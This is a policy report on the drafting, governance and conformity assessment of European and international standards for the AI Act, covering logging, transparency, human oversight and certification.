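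prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, according to Portail Qualité's list of July 2026, which gives logging as the subject of Part 1 and human oversight as the subject of Part 3. StandICT also lists Part 2 as transparency, but DIN's out-of-date entry, for a project that began in May 2025, still lists it as accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's list doesn't mention accuracy and robustness, but it names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, and that work may continue under another number.

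The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. The human oversight draft followed in the summer. In Germany, DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

JTC 21's logging draft takes some of its requirements from three other standards, on quality management, risk management and the ISO/IEC approach to logging. All three were unfinished when the enquiry opened, so commenters could not yet know everything the draft would require. The page headings also misnumber the draft as prEN 18226-1.

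### The draft that failed its vote

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first of the AI Act standards to reach an enquiry, and it failed the vote, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national members voted in favour, and those members represented too little of the population. National bodies submitted 1,288 comments.

The editor proposed an answer to each of the 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those answers. Discussing every comment for two minutes would have taken 43 hours, more than five eight-hour days, so the group could discuss only the answers that somebody had challenged. This is a sensible way to handle so many comments, but it gives the editor a lot of influence and favours participants with enough staff to read every answer and object in time.

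The draft advanced quickly even though its enquiry had not been positive. By May, the logging draft referred to it as "FprEN 18286", the label for a final draft. Because of the enquiry result, it presumably went on to a formal vote. In July, Portail Qualité listed it as published as EN 18286:2026.

European Parliament Research gives October 2026 as the publication date. The two dates may refer to different steps, such as approval and release. European Parliament Research links to CEN's catalogue, which suggests the October date refers to publication by CEN and CENELEC, not citation in the *Official Journal*. The difference matters to a software firm because only citation brings the presumption of conformity.

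The failed vote is evidence that national bodies don't simply approve what the committee sends them. A failed vote also need not cause a long delay, since the later of the two publication dates came about eight months after the enquiry ended.

### New dates for high-risk systems

The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for credit scoring and the other high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in products covered by other safety laws by a year, to 2 August 2028.

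Critics doubt that a delay solves much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. Raposo sees the Act's real faults as overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, which a later date can't change. But the delay does help the loan system's supplier if the standards arrive before the rules apply.

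The standards may only just be ready in time. The logging draft's catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the rules apply to credit scoring. In Germany, the human oversight draft came out nine weeks after the logging draft. If it stays nine weeks behind, it would be published at the start of August 2027, four months before the rules apply. In those four months, the Commission would have to assess and cite the standard, and the firm would have to change its product. The transparency part is further behind.

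The new dates do not depend on the standards, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a substitute. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. It also said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, though this guidance would not give a presumption of conformity.

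By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the loan chatbot. It points providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice.

### The international route

ISO and IEC have been no faster, though they had no legal deadline. The AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) dates the start of TS 8200 to August 2021 and its publication to 10 April 2024. That is 32 months, even though a Technical Specification follows a shorter route. The transparency taxonomy took about four years and the explainability specification about five. The guidance on human oversight, which SC 42 agreed to ballot in 2023, was still in development in July 2026.

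By comparison, the 23 months the Commission originally allowed for a whole set of standards looks unrealistic. The drafts also had to contain requirements precise enough to support a law, whereas much of the international work consists of definitions and advice.

Europe has saved time by reusing international texts where it could. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the taxonomy as a final European draft in June 2025. The taxonomy was easy to reuse because it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, may go further. ETUC expected it to support at least part of Article 12 if the Commission assesses it favourably.

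JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for quality management because the Commission concluded that the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for the AI Act. The Commission found that the two differ fundamentally in their meaning of "risk" and in their aims for a management system. ISO's management standards generally define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. If the loan system wrongly refuses tenants, the ISO approach would lead the bank to consider possible lawsuits and lost business, whereas under the Act the bank would start with the harm to the tenants.

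### Zero drafts in the United States

The US agency NIST is trying to shorten the earliest stage of writing standards. In 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts it can offer to private standards organisations as a starting point. Two early subjects are the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST published outlines for both that year and asked for comments.

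The documentation draft is directly relevant to transparency and covers much of the same material as the model and dataset levels of ISO/IEC 12792, so a firm could perhaps prepare one set of documents for both. A testing standard could be relevant to all three properties, for example by setting out how a supplier should report the number and conditions of its test halts.

A zero draft is not binding. It becomes a standard only if a standards organisation takes it up and reaches consensus, and the organisation's members can rewrite it. Publishing a zero draft lets people outside the committees comment on the text while it is easiest to change. In Europe, the public sees a draft only at the enquiry, usually after experts have argued over it for years. However, NIST's staff decide which comments to use.

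### Mandatory standards in China

China can turn a standard directly into law. Standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with "GB/T" are recommendations. The clearest Chinese example on transparency is GB 45438, which sets rules for labelling AI-generated content. It requires labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's metadata. It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a regulation from four government bodies, 11 months before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act introduced comparable duties. Like those duties, it covers only a narrow part of transparency.

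Chinese work on controllability has so far been closer to guidance. In September 2025, the national committee on cybersecurity standards helped issue a second version of an AI safety governance framework, which added preventing loss of control to its principles. A framework of this kind does not include a procedure for testing whether a halt works.

Chinese companies can read mandatory standards for free, because Chinese law requires the government to publish them in full. The state's role also makes clear who is responsible for the rules. But it gives campaigners and independent experts less opportunity to oppose a draft, and the government does not need the agreement of 34 national bodies when it wants a standard quickly.

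### Who holds the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the European Commission's supervision of JTC 21. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, that the public can't see who takes part, and that such a process is unacceptable for documents with legal effect.

The two sides give conflicting figures for industry's share of the seats. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and reported that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites the committee's own spring 2025 survey, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

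Both figures could be right. Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 146 replied. "More than half" means at least 74 of them, so at most 72 were from industry. If all 49 who did not reply worked for industry, its share could be as high as 62% (121 of 195). ETUC itself warns in its newsletter that the results may not be representative. The categories also differ, because a freelance consultant with corporate clients might tick "independent" in a survey but count as a consultant in the campaigners' analysis. Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would resolve most of the disagreement.

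The number of seats is a poor measure of influence, since someone with a seat also needs time to use it. In slides for a January 2026 meeting of committee officers (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies vote, and ETUC doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34. It has the right to give a formal opinion on a draft, but said this right has "limited teeth".

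The EU pays some of these costs. The Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work. Divided among 34 countries, ETUC's grant would come to less than €11,000 each, which would not pay for an expert on every national committee even if ETUC spent it all on AI.

The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also notes that a small-business association leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The defence is strongest on matters such as log formats, where engineers from competing firms will notice each other's mistakes, and weaker where all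 suppliers have the same interest. For example, every seller of loan software would prefer a standard that leaves the bank to prevent automation bias.

### Confidential meetings

JTC 21 publishes neither its minutes nor a list of participants. Its code of conduct also forbids members to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of this same code of conduct.

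When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the committee members' affiliations, officials answered that they held no documents with this information, although seven Commission officials are registered as observers and attend meetings alongside the members. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes part of the law. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this ruling applies to a standard only once the Commission has cited it in the *Official Journal*. It says that releasing preparatory documents before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which it has to protect.

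European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho read the judgment more cautiously in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president dated 30 April 2026. In her reading, the court had required access to finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

There is a stronger case for publishing a list of participants than for publishing full minutes. Publishing minutes could discourage engineers from speaking frankly about weaknesses in their employers' products, which the committee needs to hear about. A list of names and employers would not reveal who said what. It also seems unlikely to harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, since they sell documents rather than membership lists.

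### Paying to read a draft

Reading a draft can cost money, even though the public enquiry is supposed to let anyone comment. DIN sells the 24-page logging draft from €90.50 and the human oversight draft from €105.20. The logging draft takes requirements from three other standards, so readers may have to buy those as well to understand all of it.

According to CEN (2025), all 34 of its national members make drafts available on request and have a way to receive comments, and 31 run an online commenting platform. The Council of the EU's slides also describe the consultations as open to all interested parties. Someone who knows about the enquiry and which website it is on may therefore be able to read a draft without buying it, but most loan applicants and many small companies will not know.

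Standards bodies pay for their work with income from sales, so free access would require other funding, such as public money or higher membership fees. Higher fees could worsen the imbalance on the committees. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, calls for easier public access and adequate funding for small firms, unions and civil society. Asking for both makes sense, because organisations that can't spare anyone to read a draft gain little from free access to it.

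### Value judgements in technical clauses

The most serious objection is that some choices in these standards concern what people owe one another, and technical knowledge can't settle them. This would be true even if the committee were perfectly balanced and published everything. For example, a committee writing a standard for the loan system might have to decide how many creditworthy tenants the system may wrongly refuse before an officer must review every case, or how many applications one officer may check in an hour.

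BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) argues that EU laws should not leave matters such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights to standards bodies. BEUC wants laws detailed enough to limit those bodies' discretion, and an EU review board to check each proposal for delegated lawmaking before it goes ahead.

The Commission replies that it controls the start and end of the process, since it writes the request and assesses the finished text before citing it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Those requirements use words such as "effective" and "appropriate", which many different thresholds could satisfy.

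Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, different people should be able to reproduce the tests, and committees should avoid interpreting the law. These demands can be hard to reconcile. If JTC 21 limits each officer to six applications an hour, it has interpreted "effective" oversight, but if it writes only that officers need enough time, it has left the choice to the supplier or the bank. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. This may push a standard on human oversight towards buttons and screens and away from staffing, although the evidence on automation bias suggests that workload matters at least as much.

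Legislators could not realistically set such figures for every kind of system, and they would be slow to correct a bad one. It might be better for the committee to design the test and explain how each possible threshold would affect people, and for a public authority to choose the threshold. The committee could report, for example, that a limit of six applications an hour would catch 80% of wrong refusals and a limit of 12 would catch 60%. People accountable to voters would then weigh the extra cost against the extra wrong refusals.

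### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision, which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews their work before approving it, and is working to increase civil society's participation.

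The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested how. Two days later, the office put this request in the title of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), so someone who reads only the title might think the Commission had lost the case.

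The Ombudsman largely rejected the charge that the Commission supervises the work too loosely, but took the complaint about secrecy seriously. The decision does not judge JTC 21 itself, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The suggestions are not binding, but the Commission could act on them without a new law, for instance by requiring in its next standardisation request that participants' affiliations be published. If it did so soon, the change could also affect the AI Act standards, because the transparency draft is still to come.

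## What an assessment of conformity can show

A finished standard doesn't show that any product meets it, so someone has to check. ISO and IEC call this conformity assessment, the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of guidance for people who design assessments, lists products, processes, services, data, claims, persons and organisations as possible objects.

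For the loan system, an assessor might confirm any of these statements:

- *Product*: version 4.2 pauses within 60 seconds of an officer's instruction.
- *Process*: the software firm tests the pause function before every release.
- *Organisation*: the firm has made somebody responsible for AI risks and audits its own work.

The statement about testing could be true even if the pause function failed every test, because it doesn't cover what the firm does with the results. A bank that reads "certified" in a brochure should therefore ask what the certificate covers.

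A buyer should also ask who issued a statement of conformity. ISO and IEC call a supplier's own statement a declaration, and use "certification" only for a statement by an independent third party. Accreditation is a third party's confirmation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. None of these statements by itself gives the buyer a legal guarantee.

### A certificate for the organisation

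ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the organisation must plan how it treats AI risks, assess the impact of its systems, hold internal audits and management reviews, and correct faults. The standard applies to organisations that develop or use AI, so both the firm and the bank could hold a certificate.

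Suppose the firm has a management system and has set a target of pausing the loan system within 60 seconds. In March, the pause fails at the busiest hour. Staff record the failure, inform the managers and schedule a repair for the autumn. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the management system works, because the firm set a target, tested against it and planned a correction. But until the repair is made, the bank still can't pause the loan system at the busiest hour.

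The certificate is equally weak evidence of transparency and explainability. The firm could have a sound procedure for approving its instructions for use and still leave the error rate for tenants out of them. It could review every refusal letter for tone and spelling without testing whether the reasons given are true.

Some experts who commented on the ISO/IEC draft also objected that an organisation with a management system sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and that these may fall short of what others expect. The organisation can also limit the management system to one part of its business, so the bank should check that the certificate covers the team that built the loan system.

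The certificate is still useful because an audit of the firm's procedures gives at least some evidence of how it will handle a fault in version 4.3, which a test of version 4.2 does not.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is closer to the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft, sampled in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. This definition leaves out customers' expectations, which count in the general quality standard ISO 9001, so a loan system that satisfies the bank using it could still be of poor quality if it doesn't meet regulatory requirements.

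Under the draft, the provider has to:

1. Identify the legal requirements for its AI systems and review them systematically.
2. Decide which systems its quality management covers.
3. Write a compliance strategy that includes the Act's "essential requirements", among them record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.
4. Choose how to meet each of these, by a cited harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, another standard or a technical solution of its own.

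Other clauses cover testing, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The published wording may differ, because the draft failed its first vote.

This gives the firm less freedom than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the firm can't leave human oversight out of its strategy. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft, adamleonsmith adds that the standard may not allow the provider to make arbitrary choices, such as picking from a list of controls.

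EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation. JTC 21 intends it to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with the articles on logging, transparency and human oversight. An auditor can use it to check whether the firm has a plan for letting officers pause the loan system, but would need another document to decide how quickly the system should pause. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration with respect to controllability, transparency and explainability.

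### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act has several routes for assessing high-risk systems, and some involve a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved for the task. The table follows the European Commission's page *Article 43*. According to a notice on the page, it doesn't yet include the Digital Omnibus's amendments to the article.

| System | Who assesses it |
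| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names |

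The firm assesses its loan system by the first of these routes, which the Act calls internal control. It verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements, and checks the design and development process. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps.

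ISO/IEC calls the result a declaration. When the firm tells the bank that the loan system conforms to the AI Act, it's possible that nobody outside the firm has tested the pause function or read the instructions. The bank can ask for the test records, and an authority can investigate later, but the Act doesn't require an outsider to check the system before the sale.

The Commission can move credit scoring and the other Annex III uses to assessment by a notified body, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a constraint because assessors who understand both lending and machine learning are probably hard to find.

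Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management. If the rules already applied in December 2026, the maker of a biometric system such as a face-recognition camera would have to use a notified body, because the harmonised standards that would let it assess itself don't exist yet. The loan system's assessment route doesn't depend on those standards.

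A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. The provider could describe monthly retraining in its original documentation and avoid repeating the assessment each time, as long as the retraining stays within that description.

### New documents on assessment

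ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. *prEN ISO/IEC 42006*, an entry from the Lithuanian standards body (LSD), shows that a European version was open for comment until 10 October 2026. The standard should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but they would still cover organisations rather than individual AI systems.

The document that ETUC lists as ISO/IEC 42107 is ISO/IEC 42007 in ISO's catalogue. It gives guidance on building an assessment scheme, the set of rules that fixes what an assessor examines, against which requirements and by what method. It began as the 2024 draft, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) set a deadline of 3 November 2026 for German readers to comment on it. A banking association could use the guidance to set up a certificate for loan software, but would have to choose the requirements itself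 because the guidance is for schemes of every kind. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes a European draft for much the same readers.

ISO/IEC 26582 would apply to the AI system itself. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26582*, the vote on whether to start the project closed on 30 April 2026, and the standard would set requirements for assessing functional correctness, which roughly means that the system gives right results. A certificate could therefore confirm how accurately the loan model predicts repayment. But the quality model behind the proposal, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, treats user controllability and transparency as separate from functional correctness, so an accurate model could pass even if nobody could pause or understand it.

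BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741* explains that assessors describe AI systems in inconsistent ways, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, two certifiers may both certify "the loan system" when one tested only the loan model and the other also tested the officers' screen and the payment software. The proposed standard would set the minimum contents of a system description.

### Whether anyone can certify the three properties

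There is a serious argument that nobody can yet certify controllability, transparency or explainability:

1. A certificate states that something fulfils specified requirements, so certification needs requirements.
2. Those requirements need criteria that two competent assessors would apply alike. Otherwise the result depends on which assessor the supplier hires.
3. Words such as "appropriate" and "relevant", which the definition of transparency uses, don't supply such criteria.

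ISO/IEC accepted part of this in the 2024 draft. The draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including controllability, transparency and explainability. But according to a drafting note, conformity assessment "will not be possible" for a property that nobody can state as specified requirements. The draft's table of controls, assessment methods and reference standards for each property was still blank.

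Certification needs requirements by definition, but ISO and IEC allow a specified requirement to be general as well as detailed. "The system shall be transparent" would formally qualify, so the argument depends mainly on the demand that assessors agree.

That demand is reasonable, but even a simple test can't guarantee perfect agreement. A loan system that fails on average once in 200 halts still has about a 22% chance of completing a test of 300 halts without a failure, so two assessors who each run the test will disagree about 35% of the time. If the system fails once in 10,000 halts, they will disagree only about 6% of the time. A precise criterion can therefore still give inconsistent results for a borderline system, although testing more halts would help.

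More test halts wouldn't help assess a requirement that letters be "understandable to applicants". Suppose two assessors read the same 100 refusal letters. One approves 80 and the other approves 70, including 60 that both approve. They agree on 70 letters, the 60 they both approve and the 10 they both reject. If they had approved letters at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 62. Their agreement is barely better than chance because each has a different idea of what applicants understand.

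The definition of transparency uses vague words such as "appropriate", but a requirement can be more specific. A committee can replace "appropriate information" with a list for a particular use. The definition of controllability doesn't use those vague words, but deciding whether a state is safe still takes judgement. Each property has some requirements that a tester can check and others that need judgement.

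| Property | A tester can check that | Somebody has to judge whether |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllability | The system pauses within 60 seconds at the busiest hour | The paused state is safe for applicants who are waiting |
| Transparency | The instructions give the error rate for tenants, and a new test confirms it | The instructions contain everything relevant to the bank |
| Explainability | Applicants predict decisions better with the letter than without it | The improvement is large enough to call the letter understandable |

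A certifier could confirm today that a specific version of a system passed a specific test for a specific audience, but could not meaningfully certify simply that the system "is explainable". Choosing the threshold for passing is still a value judgement, but once someone has set it, two assessors can apply it in much the same way.

No single threshold is likely to suit every system. According to BSI's page on a guide to evaluating AI quality, the guide sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary with the system. A 60-second pause, for example, may be fine for personal loans but useless for a car. Certificates will therefore probably have to come from schemes for particular uses.

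### Auditing the process and the reasons

Defenders of process standards reply that an auditor doesn't need a single metric. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can check whether the firm named an audience for its letters, chose a test, wrote down its reasons for the threshold, and acted on the results.

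The checks can go beyond paperwork. For risks to fundamental rights, possible forms of verification in the 2025 draft of EN 18286 include consultation with people who may be affected, testing under real conditions and review by independent experts. An auditor could ask which tenants the firm consulted and what it changed afterwards.

An auditor can also show that written reasons are wrong. Suppose the firm justifies a two-minute pause by stating that staff notice faults within six minutes and that no payment leaves before evening. The auditor can compare both statements with the event logs. If staff took 40 minutes to notice the last three faults, the justification fails, and the auditor doesn't need a general measure of controllability to establish this.

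The reply is weaker when the facts are right but the choice is poor. The firm might write that a one-day pause is acceptable because its loans are small. An auditor who checks only that a reason exists would accept this. Deciding whether the reason is good enough would require the kind of judgement that the audit was supposed to avoid. The bank can still read the reason and refuse to buy.

Process audits and product tests therefore work best together. Some experts who commented on the 2024 ISO/IEC draft thought certifying both the system and the organisation was the strongest combination. Others replied that many product certification schemes already include the management system, so a new label such as "joint certification" would only confuse buyers.

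The combination matters more for AI than for most products because suppliers update the software often. The 2024 draft did not specify how much a supplier can patch a certified system before it needs a new assessment. If the firm replaces version 4.2 a month after the bank buys it, the report on 300 successful halts describes a system that the bank no longer uses. The bank then has to rely on the firm's procedures, and the contract should require the firm to repeat the halts for each new version and send the bank the results.
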